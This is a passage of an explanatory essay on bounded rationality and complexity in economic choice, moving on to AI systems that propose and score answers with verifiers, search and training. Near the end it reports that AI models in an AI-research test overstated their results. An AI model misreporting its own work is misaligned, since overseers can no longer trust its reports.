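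The small size of the problems is a more serious limitation. Six items make 64 combinations and five variables have 32 settings, so a computer could try them all instantly. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, but Franco and colleagues kept the size of each task fixed. Their results show that features that slow down solvers also cause people to make mistakes, but not that the effort people need grows exponentially as problems get larger. To test that, researchers could give people an NP-hard task and a tractable one, such as finding the quickest route on a street grid, and compare how performance on each declines with problem size.

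The experiments also don't test Camara's theorems, which concern product menus with uncertain outcomes. The knapsack problem has a weight limit and involves no risk.

Finally, it was easy to get a high score in these knapsack problems. Filling the pack at random already gave 85.3% of the best value, so even a person who searched badly would score well. By contrast, Camara's investor with a hundred decisions gets only a fifth of the best score if she makes each decision separately. People who reach 97.4% with a knapsack might do much worse on a menu like hers, where the obvious way of choosing scores badly and there is no running total on a screen to show them this.

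## Choosing a model of a decision-maker with limited computation

A modeller who accepts that people can't always find the best option still has to assume something about how they choose. Some models make it hard to score an option, and others make it hard to search through many options. The simplest model ignores both difficulties and assumes that people choose the option with the highest utility.

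### The as-if defence

The traditional defence of plain maximization is that people need only behave *as if* they maximize. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman compared them to an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots well by assuming that he calculates the angles with exact formulas, even though he doesn't. On this view, it doesn't matter that consumer theory, read literally, requires shoppers to solve a problem that Gilboa and colleagues show is NP-hard.

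The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a billiard player practises a few kinds of shot thousands of times, while a shopper keeps meeting new combinations of products and prices. Bossaerts and colleagues also object that choosing as if one had solved a hard problem amounts to solving it. Anyone using this defence therefore needs a reason to think that the shopper's choices could look like maximization without being hard to make.

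Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman point out in *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* (2011) that economists see only prices and purchases. Economists then ask whether some utility function would explain those purchases. Even if a function that is hard to maximize would explain them, one that is easier to maximize might too.

We have to restrict which utility functions count as explanations. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) notes that a constant utility function explains every possible record, since a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything. Economists therefore usually require that more of any product is better. Some records then have no explanation, such as that of a shopper who buys basket A on Monday, when the same money would have bought basket B and an extra loaf, and buys B on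 Tuesday, when the same money would have bought A and an extra loaf.

Echenique and his co-authors prove that if some utility function explains a finite record of purchases, then so does one that is "easy to maximize in every budget set" (quoted from their summary, *Complexity and economics*, 2011). They conclude that computational limits have no observable consequences for consumer theory.

### Building an easy utility function from a shopping record

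A small example shows how such a function can exist. Suppose a shop sells three products in whole units, and we have records of a customer's purchases for two weeks.

| | Bread | Cheese | Wine | She buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £4 | £8 | 2 bread, 1 wine | £10 |
| Week 2 | £1 | £3 | £12 | 1 bread, 2 cheese | £7 |

In week 1 she could have bought the second basket for £9, so she must like the first at least as much. In week 2 the first basket would have cost £14, so her purchase doesn't contradict this. We therefore list the first basket above the second. With a longer record, we list each basket above all the others she could have afforded when she bought it. Ignoring ties, we can do this whenever some utility function explains the record, because only a cycle of preferences would prevent it.

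We define a utility function that ranks any basket by the highest-ranked basket on the list that it contains. If two baskets tie, the one with more bread ranks higher. If they still tie, we compare cheese, and then wine. More of any product is always better under this function, and it explains both weeks' purchases.

This utility function is also easy to maximize. At any new prices, the shopper goes down the list to the first basket she can afford, buys it, and spends what is left on as much bread as possible, then cheese, then wine. If bread costs £2, cheese £3 and wine £9, and she has £16, she buys the first basket for £13 and one more loaf. If she has only £10, she buys the second basket for £8 and one more loaf. With sixty products and a list of 200 baskets, pricing the whole list takes only 12,000 multiplications.

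The function fits her past purchases perfectly, but that gives us no reason to believe its forecast that she will spend all her spare money on bread. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012) notes that utility functions built from a record of purchases tend to be as long as the record and to overfit it. It also describes an earlier proof that if we assume only that more is better, no method can guarantee useful predictions from any finite number of purchases, however much computing it uses.

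### Why Camara reaches a different result

Camara finds that computational limits have strong consequences for behaviour, but his theorems don't contradict this one. One difference is that Echenique and his co-authors explain a finite set of past choices, while Camara considers what the decision-maker would choose from every menu, including menus nobody has offered her. The list of baskets works only because the record of past choices is finite.

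The other difference is risk. When a shopper faces no risk, her purchases show only how she ranks baskets, so we can choose a convenient function with that ranking. Choices between lotteries also show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose an investor makes two decisions that depend on the same toss of a fair coin, and in each she can have £100 on heads or £99 on tails. She takes heads in one and tails in the other. If her utility were a sum of one term per decision, she would take heads both times, because £100 is better than £99 in each. This pair of choices is therefore enough to show that the decisions interact. If she also treats all decisions alike, Camara's first theorem implies that maximizing her expected utility is intractable unless P = NP.

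Plain maximization is therefore a reasonable way to summarize a fixed record of purchases and to model choices from menus on which a fast method of choosing exists. But the theorem about finite records does not support forecasts that assume people will find the best option on large new menus.

### Stopping at an option that is good enough

Herbert Simon's alternative was *satisficing*. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level, a score that counts as good enough, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. She raises the level if good options turn up easily and lowers it if the search takes too long.

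Her effort depends on how common acceptable options are. If a share p of the options reaches her level and she examines them at random, she scores an average of 1/p options. A man who would accept any shirt in the best tenth looks at about ten shirts, whether the shop stocks fifty thousand or fifty million.

When an option consists of many decisions, however, high scores can be extremely rare. Suppose each of the council's sixty road projects has a right answer, and a plan scores one point for every project the council gets right. If the council tests random plans, it will need about 148 tests on average to find one that scores at least 40, about 12 million to reach 50, and 1.15 quintillion to reach 60. (The score here is a simple sum, but satisficing makes no use of such structure.)

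Whether satisficing is realistic depends largely on the aspiration level. Van Rooij and colleagues showed that reaching even a modest target score can be hard, so a modeller can't assume that settling for "good enough" solves the computational problem.

Satisficing can be the best possible policy if scoring options is the only part of the search that takes effort. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the effort of scoring an option is equivalent to losing 2 points. The searcher should accept the first option that scores above 80. If she already has an 80, scoring another option has a 20% chance of improving on it, by 10 points on average, so the expected gain is 2 points, which exactly offsets the effort. With this rule she scores five options on average and ends with an average score of 90, or 80 after subtracting the effort. But to calculate the right threshold, she has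 to know how the scores are spread, and Simon doubted that people usually know this.

### Choosing an algorithm and paying to run it

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, assume that the decision-maker chooses an algorithm, which then picks the option. Her utility depends on both the result and the cost of running the algorithm. The value of an algorithm M is

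Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where the sum covers every input t and every state of the world s, O is the algorithm's output and C is its cost. The modeller decides whether C stands for running time, memory, the size of the algorithm or even the difficulty of thinking of it.

In their main example, someone sees a number below 2^40 and either says whether it is prime or passes. She wins $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. Suppose she has no computer, and a complete test by hand would take time that she values at $700. A quick method costs her $5 but settles only 60% of the numbers, and she passes on the rest. She does better with the quick method, which earns her about $595 on average, than with the complete test, which earns her $300.

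The best algorithm also depends on which inputs she expects. Fewer than 4% of the numbers below 2^40 are prime, so if each is equally likely, she can earn about $925 on average by always answering "not prime", without any calculation.

Once she has seen the number, the best algorithm just prints "prime" or "not prime" and stops, but she doesn't know which of the two to run. Halpern and colleagues therefore give her beliefs about how algorithms behave, for example a two-thirds chance that a certain method will finish on time. She may even give some probability to something mathematically impossible, such as 91 being prime, although 91 is 7 × 13. Standard decision theory rules out such doubts because it assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know.

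This approach explains some familiar biases as sensible ways to save effort. If every piece of evidence takes effort to absorb, a person should stop once the next piece is unlikely to change her mind enough to be worth the effort. Her first impressions then count for more than later evidence. Two people with slightly different starting beliefs can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, because one of them stops before the stronger half arrives.

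The approach also gives a value to information that reveals nothing new about what a decision-maker cares about. Halpern and colleagues imagine a valuable secret in a safe whose combination has forty binary digits. The first twenty digits reveal nothing about the secret, so a standard calculation gives them no value, but knowing them cuts the number of combinations to try from about 1.1 trillion to about a million.

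Because the modeller can include any penalty for computation, this framework can represent a decision-maker who finds it hard to score options, to choose among them, or both. This freedom also makes the framework difficult to test, because we can usually find penalties that would make odd behaviour optimal. The modeller should therefore fix the penalties before looking at the behaviour.

### Paying for departures from habit

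Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, use one particular cost. The decision-maker begins with habits or prior knowledge, which give each option x a probability Q(x). After thinking, she chooses with new probabilities P(x), which maximize

Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The first sum is her expected utility. The second measures how far she has moved from her habits, and a larger α reduces the penalty for moving. In the solution, P(x) is proportional to Q(x)e^(αU(x)), so she chooses better options more often, but not always. Suppose a diner picks soup and pie equally often out of habit, and the utility of pie is one point higher. With α = 0 he keeps to his habit. With α = 1 he picks pie 73% of the time, and with α = 3 he picks it 95% of the time.

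The diner can choose with these probabilities without calculating them. He draws an option at random according to his habits and accepts it with probability e^(α(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the best attainable score. If he rejects it, he draws again. With α = 1, he always accepts pie when he draws it and accepts soup 37% of the times he draws it, so he ends up with pie 73% of the time.

As with satisficing, the number of draws depends on how common good options are. Ortega and colleagues simulate a million options whose scores are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, so a randomly drawn option scores a third on average. By their formulas, a chooser with α = 10 needs about 19 draws and gets an average score of 0.89, while one with α = 100 needs about 199 draws and gets 0.99. These figures would be the same for a billion options with scores spread in the same way.

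The model includes an information cost for choosing but none for scoring, because it assumes that each option takes the same fixed time to score. Even for choosing, this cost can be a poor guide to time, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of draws needed to find a target. Finding one plan among 2^60 has only six times the information cost of finding one among 1,024, but it takes about a quadrillion times as many draws.

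The sampling procedure can also be very slow when an option consists of many decisions. With α = 1, the council's plans would get about 44 of the sixty projects right on average, but it would need about 7.9 billion draws to find each plan. The procedure compares each drawn plan with a perfect one, so it would accept a plan with 44 right decisions only about once in nine million times. If the council instead took the first plan with at least 44 right decisions, it would need only about 5,100 draws.

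The model is more convincing for someone who often faces similar choices, doesn't always choose the same way, and can usually find a good option close to her habitual ones. Its formula also has the advantage of making definite predictions from a single number, α.

### Looking for the best program

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed another standard, *bounded optimality*, in 1995. A program l is bounded optimal for a machine M and an environment E if it maximizes V(l, M, E), the expected utility of running l on M in E, over all programs that M can run.

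This standard includes no separate penalty for time. Slow programs do badly because circumstances change while they are running. For example, a haulage firm may have ten minutes each morning between the last order and the first departure. A program that finds the shortest rounds in an hour is useless to the firm, while one that takes five minutes to find rounds 2% longer may be the best it can get. The program has to both score the options and choose one within the ten minutes, so the modeller doesn't need to decide which of these steps takes a lot of computation.

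Proving that a program is exactly the best for a given machine is very hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. On hard enough cases, the program must do at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as any other program does on the original machine. This standard ignores constant factors, much as the definition of polynomial time does.

Such a factor can make up for not knowing the deadline. Suppose the firm's program needs to know in advance how long it may run. The firm can run it for one minute, then start again for two minutes, then four, then eight, and use the rounds from the last completed run. If the deadline comes after the first minute, that run lasted at least a quarter of the time available. With a computer four times as fast, the firm would therefore do as well as if it had known the deadline and used the original computer.

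In 2020 Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths described a related method for psychologists, called *resource-rational analysis*. The researcher describes the problem people face, lists the mental operations they could use and the time and effort each takes, and works out which strategy has the best average result after subtracting for that time and effort. She then compares this strategy with what people do, and revises her assumptions if the two differ.

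Edward Vul and colleagues published an analysis of this kind in 2014. Suppose someone must guess which of two events will happen, and the chance of the first is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. She can't state the chance, but she can imagine possible outcomes, and the first event happens in each one with its true probability. If she imagines one outcome and goes with it, she is right 67% of the time. If she imagines three and goes with the majority, she is right 70% of the time, and even an unlimited number would raise this only to 75%. If each guess takes two seconds plus one second per imagined outcome, she makes 13.3 correct guesses a minute with one outcome and only 8.4 with three.

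In that example there are only two options, so all the computation goes into judging how good each one is. A resource-rational model can also account for the computation needed to search a huge menu, but only if the researcher includes the search among the mental operations.

### The regress

All models that optimize the use of computation face the same objection, because finding the best way to use computation itself takes computation. Ortega and colleagues state this formally. Suppose a person can't maximize her utility function U, so we assume she maximizes U − C, where C is a penalty for the computation she uses. But U − C is just another utility function, and maximizing it takes computation that C doesn't include. If we subtract a penalty for that computation too, we get a third function with the same problem, and so on without end. They add that each new problem is typically harder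 than the one before.

The same difficulty affects a designer who wants a bounded optimal program. If she could always find the best program quickly, she could also solve any hard choice problem quickly. She would describe an environment with only one menu, find the best program for it, run it and read off the best option.

One reply is that the person never solves the larger problem. Ortega and colleagues assume that she simply tries to maximize U until something interrupts her at a moment she can't foresee, and then takes the best option she has found. To an observer, she seems to have weighed the benefits of thinking against the effort it takes. The assumption fits Bossaerts's finding that people seem to discover how hard a problem is by working on it, but the modeller has to explain where the interruptions come from.

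Defenders of bounded optimality can reply that a designer, or evolution, does the hard work in advance, and that many decisions then benefit from it. A haulage firm can reasonably spend a month choosing a program that it will run every morning for ten years. That repeated use justifies a long search, but it doesn't guarantee that the firm will find the best program.

A third approach takes into account that people know little about their own thinking. Gabaix and Graeber (2024), in *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, use this imperfect metacognition to stop the regress and to predict how people with less insight into their own thinking behave differently.

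In practice, the regress can stop once the higher-level problem is small. If the firm compares three routing programs, it can run each one on last year's orders and choose the best of the three. Similarly, an economist can assume that people learn from experience which of a few named strategies works best for them. If she assumes instead that they have found the best of all possible strategies, she is again assuming that they can solve a problem that may be intractable.

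### How hard it is to compare two options

Economists have recently developed measures of how complex a choice is. Most of this work concerns how hard it is to compare two options, so a modeller shouldn't use it to predict how people choose from a huge menu.

In the theory that Shubatt and Yang (2024) present in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, people receive a noisy impression of which of two options is better. The impression is more reliable when the following ratio is higher:

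(difference in value) / (dissimilarity of the two options).

The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect, and it falls when the person has to weigh advantages against disadvantages. Three of their lotteries illustrate this:

- A pays $27 with probability 25% and $3 otherwise, so it averages $9.
- B pays $9 for certain.
- C pays $20 with probability 20% and $3.20 otherwise, so it averages $6.56.

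A and B each pay $2.44 more than C on average, but A is easier to compare with C. For someone who cares only about the average, we measure how dissimilar two lotteries are by lining up their outcomes from worst to best and averaging the size of the gaps. B pays $5.80 more than C in the worst 80% of cases and $11 less in the best 20%, so the average gap is $6.84, and the ratio of the $2.44 difference to that gap is 0.36. For A and C, the average gap is only $2.74, and the ratio is 0.89.

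In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, people made more mistakes when the ratio was low. When they compared products with several features, they made mistakes more than four times as often at the lowest ratios as at the highest.

Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, derived a similar measure from data. They gave people 2,220 problems, paid them a bonus for identifying which of two lotteries had the higher average, and looked for features that predicted mistakes. The most important feature was the average gap between the lotteries minus the difference in their averages, which is $0.30 for A and C and $4.40 for B and C. They then tested an index based on such features on about a million decisions. People were 35 to 39 percentage points more likely to contradict their own earlier choices on the most complex problems than on the simplest.

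These mistakes can mislead an economist who assumes that people maximize utility. Suppose someone cares only about her average payoff and chooses between a lottery and a certain payment slightly below the lottery's average. If the lottery is hard to evaluate, she will pick the certain payment nearly half the time and look risk-averse. If the certain payment were slightly above the average, she would look risk-seeking. Enke and Shubatt found that letting the amount of noise depend on complexity improved the fit of a standard model by 14%.

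Both measures describe the work of evaluating and comparing options already presented to the person, so they belong on the scoring side. Shubatt and Yang extend their theory to larger menus by giving the person a noisy impression of every pair of options. Four options make six pairs, but the council's plans make about 6.6 × 10^35. Shubatt and Yang treat the effect of menu size as a separate subject that other theories address. Gabaix and Graeber's measure rises with the number of components that matter to a decision, but it describes how hard the thinking is for people, not whether a fast method of choosing exists.

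### When an extra option changes the choice

Standard theory assumes that a decision-maker who is given an additional option will either choose it or keep her original choice. But in *NP-hardness in preference elicitation*, a 2018 blog post, David MacIver shows that someone who has to spend resources on computation can sensibly break this rule.

Suppose a woman has a long 3-SAT problem. Solving it would cost her £1,000, but she could check any one setting of the variables for 10p. She thinks there is an even chance that a solution exists. The following three options use MacIver's scheme with illustrative prizes:

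- £100 for certain.
- £110 if one particular setting, written in the offer, solves the problem.
- £120 if the problem has any solution at all.

If she must choose between the £100 and the £120 prize, she takes the £100. The £120 prize is worth £60 to her on average, and finding out whether she would win it costs far more than she could gain.

Now someone adds the £110 option. She pays 10p to check the setting and finds that it works. This proves that the problem has a solution, so the £120 prize is certain and she takes it. Adding the £110 option has changed her choice, even though she didn't choose that option. Her choices between pairs also form a cycle. She prefers the £120 prize to the £110 prize because it pays more whenever the smaller one pays. She prefers the £110 prize to £100 once she has checked the setting. But she prefers £100 to the £120 prize when those are her only two options.

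The new option helped the woman because its description contained a setting worth checking. It gave her no new facts about the problem, just as Mary gave John none when she compared his morning coffee with a car. If the woman had already known which setting to check, she would have checked it when she had only two options, and there would have been no cycle.

In Shubatt and Yang's theory, an unchosen option can also change a choice, but through mistakes. If a job applicant finds it hard to compare two offers, a third that is clearly worse than the second may lead her to overrate the second. MacIver's woman makes no mistake, and Halpern and colleagues' framework can represent her as consistently choosing the best way to compute, even though her choices between options are inconsistent. A modeller who expects computation to take time or effort should therefore not treat every such inconsistency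 as irrational, or drop options from the menu just because nobody picks them.

### Matching the model to the situation

| Situation | Suitable model | Cost it includes |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed record of purchases, or menus with a known fast method | Plain maximization | None |
| Options arrive one at a time and good ones are fairly common | Satisficing | Scoring each option examined |
| Two or three options with difficult trade-offs | Comparison complexity (Shubatt and Yang; Enke and Shubatt) | Comparing a pair |
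| Repeated, variable choices that stay close to habit | Information-limited choice (Ortega and colleagues) | Departing from habit |
| A person who can stop thinking early or pass | Paying to run an algorithm (Halpern and colleagues) | Any computing the modeller prices |
| A program written in advance for a known machine and deadline | Bounded optimality | All computing, through the deadline |
| People with a few known mental strategies | Resource-rational analysis | The mental operations the researcher lists |
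| Many interacting decisions made at once | Choice bracketing or greedy choice | Considering decisions jointly |

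## Building AI systems that generate options and score them

A language model writes its answers one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. If it can pick from 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens, so no system can score them all. Developers let the model propose a limited number of answers and use a separate test to choose among them. The test may be a proof checker, a set of trial runs for a computer program, or a *reward model*, which is a second network trained to predict how good an answer is. In the simplest design, *best-of-N*, the model writes N answers independently and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

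Best-of-N finds the best of the N answers, which may be far worse than the best possible answer. It works only if the model is likely enough to propose a good answer.

### How many attempts it takes

Suppose a firm wants a program that passes a set of trial runs, and each of the model's attempts passes with probability p. The chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If one attempt in a hundred passes, the firm needs about 300 attempts.

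The number of attempts needed rises steeply with the length of the task. If a program takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, the whole program is right about 0.5% of the time, and the firm needs about 580 attempts. With 200 steps, the chance is below one in a billion, and the firm needs about 4 billion attempts.

The 3/p rule can mislead a firm that knows only its model's average success rate. Suppose the model passes 20% of the time on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, so 2% of all attempts pass. The rule gives 150 attempts per task. With that many, the model would almost certainly solve that tenth of the tasks but still none of the rest.

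Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, generalize 1/p to a quantity that they call *coverage*. They compare the model with some better chooser and ask how many times more often the better chooser would give each answer. If it would always give one particular answer, which the model gives with probability p, the coverage is 1/p. When the scorer makes no mistakes, best-of-N falls short of the better chooser by at most roughly e^(−N/C) of the highest possible score, where C is the largest of these ratios. Taking N = 3C brings the shortfall down to 5%, in line with the 3/p rule. (If the scorer does make mistakes, drawing more answers can eventually make the result worse.)

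The theorem gives no guarantee about answers the model would never write. Like the black-box bounds, it concerns only the number of samples and scores, so it doesn't depend on whether P = NP.

Best-of-N has a practical advantage over more elaborate methods because its attempts can all run at the same time. With enough computers, 580 attempts take only as long as the slowest one.

### Checking part of an answer

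If the firm can test each step as soon as the model writes it, the system can keep the correct steps and redo only the wrong ones. Each step then takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, so a 200-step program takes about 222 attempts. If the firm can test only finished programs, the model writes about 283 billion steps on average before one program passes.

Less frequent checks can still greatly reduce the number of steps the model writes. If the system checks every k steps and redoes the whole block when it finds a mistake, the model writes 200/0.9^k steps on average.

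| Steps between checks | Steps written on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 222 |
| 5 | 339 |
| 20 | 1,645 |
| 50 | about 38,800 |
| 200 (only at the end) | about 283 billion |

When checks take a lot of computation, it is better not to check every step. Suppose one check takes as much computation as writing twenty steps. Checking after every step then takes as much computation as writing about 4,700 steps, while checking after every five steps takes as much as writing about 1,700.

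Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove how much difference checking partial answers can make in an extreme case. Suppose a model writes a sequence of sixty heads or tails at random, and the only correct answer is all heads. The model writes about 7 × 10^19 symbols on average if the system can judge only complete answers, but 120 if the system can reject each tail as soon as it appears.

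Their theorem assumes a perfect *process verifier*, which reports whether the beginning of an answer can still grow into an acceptable one and can be very hard to compute. Suppose the model must say yes or no to each of sixty sacks so that the chosen sacks weigh exactly a stated total. Anyone can check a complete answer by adding up the weights, but Botta and colleagues show that finding a correct one is NP-hard, because the task is a form of the knapsack problem. With a perfect process verifier, the model would need at most 120 checks, two for each sack. Such a verifier would be like the trader's adviser, who could always tell her whether the remaining sacks could still make a load worth £47. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program can always do that.

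Many practical step checks test only whether the latest step is valid, which is easier than testing whether it leads towards a solution. For example, a proof checker accepts any lemma with a correct proof, even if the lemma doesn't help prove the theorem. The figure of 222 step attempts applies only if a step that passes the check also leads towards a solution.

Step checks also change which answers the system tends to give. Suppose the model writes three coin tosses, at least one of which must be tails. Seven sequences are acceptable, and if the system discarded whole answers until one passed, each would be equally likely. If it checks every toss instead, then after two heads it must choose tails, so heads, heads, tails comes up a quarter of the time and each of the other six sequences an eighth. This matters to someone who wants a representative sample of solutions rather than one working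 proof.

### Going back and branching out

When valid steps can lead to a dead end, the system needs a way to undo them. Botta and colleagues tested this with a small language model trained to complete 32-symbol strings of matching brackets. They gave it unusual beginnings and collected the points at which it made a mistake. When the model continued from just before a mistake, it completed the string correctly 33% of the time, compared with 79% when it first erased the last eight symbols.

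Those eight symbols contained no error, so a perfect process verifier would have accepted them. Going back helped because the symbols had led the model into a situation unlike those in its training data, where it was likely to go wrong. A good step check should therefore account for how likely this particular model is to finish from that point, not only whether finishing is possible.

They then trained a very simple verifier on about 800 strings to decide when to go back. On the same difficult beginnings, the model succeeded 92% of the time when it could go back up to four times, six symbols each time. On 10,000 new beginnings, going back four symbols at a time reduced mistakes from about 462 to 200. When the model was already ignoring its least likely symbols, the reduction was smaller, from 240 to about 179.

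The evidence from a more realistic task is weaker. Botta and colleagues asked CodeLlama, a language model for programming, to write 800 test cases for a simple function. With a trained verifier and backtracking, 71.4% of the test cases were correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% for the best settings without a verifier. The 66.0% figure had a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

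*Tree search* keeps many partial answers at once. It gives each a provisional score, extends the promising ones, and goes back to the others if the scores of the extended ones fall. This suits tasks such as chess, where a bad step may show only much later. Tree search resembles the branch-and-bound method used to prove that the trader's load was the best, but it usually relies on estimates instead of proved bounds, so it may abandon the branch that contains the best answer.

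A tree search also shares work, because hundreds of continuations can start from the same good beginning. But it needs scores for half-finished answers that at least roughly predict how good the finished answers will be. If half-finished answers all score about the same, there is no basis for choosing one branch over another, and best-of-N is simpler.

### Training as choosing in advance

Developers can also train the model to produce good answers more often, which reduces the search needed for each new task. If training raises the chance of getting each step right from 0.9 to 0.99, a task of 200 steps needs about 21 attempts instead of 4 billion for a 95% chance of success.

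AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to play chess and Go in this way. One output of its network proposed moves and another estimated who would win. During training, a tree search explored 800 continuations before each move. The network then learned to predict the move that the search favoured, so later searches started from better proposals.

The developers do much of the computation once, before the tasks arrive. Suppose training costs $1 million and saves $2 of searching on every task. It pays for itself after 500,000 tasks, so it suits a company that handles millions of similar requests better than someone with a single difficult problem. Training and searching can also overlap. *TTT-Discover*, a method from January 2026, continues to train the model while it works on one problem.

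Training also has a coverage problem. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model never produces a good answer, training has nothing to reinforce. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a version of this for a simplified model, similar to a language model in which only the last layer can change. Unless the learner scores a large share of all possible answers, the number of samples it needs grows at least in proportion to the coverage, up to a cap that depends on how far training may move the model from its starting point. In the proof, the original model almost never gives the one good answer, so the learner must either sample until that answer turns up or search blindly through an exponential number of possible settings for the model.

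A system that needs many samples may need few scores. Foster and colleagues describe a method in which the model writes many answers but submits for scoring mainly those that differ enough from earlier ones. The number of scores it needs doesn't depend on the coverage. This helps when writing an answer takes a second of computing and scoring it takes an hour of a specialist's time.

They also show that learning step by step can be exponentially faster. Suppose a task has sixty steps and the ideal model would be twice as likely as the original to take the right step each time. The coverage is 2 for a single step but 2^60 for a complete answer. Their method trains the last step first and works backwards, much as the woman choosing between Los Angeles and Chicago worked out her purchases before she chose a city. It requires that the system can return to any partial answer and that the ideal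 model has a simple form, which may not hold for real language models.

Another of their theorems is that a method can't use both few scores and little computing time if it explores only with models that the training itself produces. The proof assumes a randomized version of the exponential time hypothesis, which the algorithms of October 2026 refute along with the original. The proof therefore no longer establishes the result, which may still be true.

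If most theorists are right, no amount of training can produce a polynomial-size network that always finds the best option in polynomial time on an NP-hard problem. The numbers inside a trained network act as the *advice* in Camara's second and third theorems. They can take any amount of work to produce, but the same numbers have to work for every menu of a given size. Such a network would therefore give every NP problem a polynomial-time method with advice, which those theorists believe is impossible. A trained network can still choose very well on menus that resemble its training data.

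### Language models and NP-hard problems

A language model searches the council's 2^60 possible plans poorly if it proposes them one at a time. But it can write a program that searches better, or pass the problem to an existing solver. An AI system planning delivery rounds can use the same kind of software that found the shortest tour of 81,998 Korean bars.

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to invent methods for an NP-hard problem, packing items into as few bins as possible. The items arrived one at a time, so the model wrote short rules for choosing each item's bin. The system ran each rule on sample problems, scored it by the number of bins it used, and gave the best rules back to the model to improve. On one set of random problems with 5,000 items each, a standard rule used about 4% more bins than a lower bound on the minimum, while the new rule used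 about 0.7% more. In 2025 a successor, AlphaEvolve, found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that frees an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

In these systems the language model searches through short programs, each a rule for choosing a solution, instead of through the solutions themselves. A good rule can then handle millions of packing problems without using the model again. Neither rule is guaranteed to do well on every problem, but both do well on the kinds of problem that the developers used to score them, which is enough for a data centre.

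The same approach works wherever a program's performance is easy to measure. To score code for graphics chips, a system only has to run it, check the output and time it. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that TTT-Discover produced code of this kind that ran over 15% faster than the best human versions. Engineers who set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best human entries but was better executed.

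### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Finding mathematical proofs is hard in general. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete if we measure computing time against n as well as the length of the statement. If proofs can be any length, no algorithm can correctly decide for every statement whether it has one.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, nevertheless released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI system. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives its length as about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, all written for the proof checker Lean.

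The Riemann Hypothesis had been open for 167 years, but one independent checker accepted the full Lean proof in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but that statement might not be the Riemann hypothesis. The communities therefore used two independent tools to compare it with the version that specialists had already examined in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. They also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Formal proofs show that two of the checkers can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

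The proof doesn't conflict with the hardness of proof search, because that hardness concerns methods that must work for every statement. NP-hardness never gave a reason to think that this particular conjecture would be too hard to prove. One success also doesn't show that proofs are easy to find in general. Many true statements may have no proof short enough for anyone to write down.

Partial checks are essential at this length. If each line had a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all 17 million were right would be about one in 10^738. But Lean can check each lemma separately, so a mistake in one doesn't invalidate the others. It can't check whether a correct lemma will be useful, so the model or the mathematician has to judge that.

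A reliable check also doesn't require anyone to understand the answer. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of several AI systems. The guide's second version is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen intermediate claims it doesn't prove, although the Lean proof is complete.

### When scoring takes an experiment

Most decisions have no automatic checker like Lean. If one idea in a thousand works, then by the 3/p rule it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding a good one. If a computer can check each idea for a cent, the checks cost $30. If each idea needs a $50 experiment, they cost $150,000. If each needs a month's trial in a hospital, testing them all is impractical.

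Research on AI itself often needs such experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. The models' reports also overstated their results. The test involved only one human method, and we can't tell from it whether the models lacked good ideas or lacked the budget to find out which of their ideas were good.

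A scorer that uses fewer resources would help, and another AI model is an obvious candidate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports relevant results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI abilities, its staff found none of the designs useful. By contrast, METR's original measurements showed that on coding and other tasks a computer can check, the length of task that leading models could complete had been doubling every four months.

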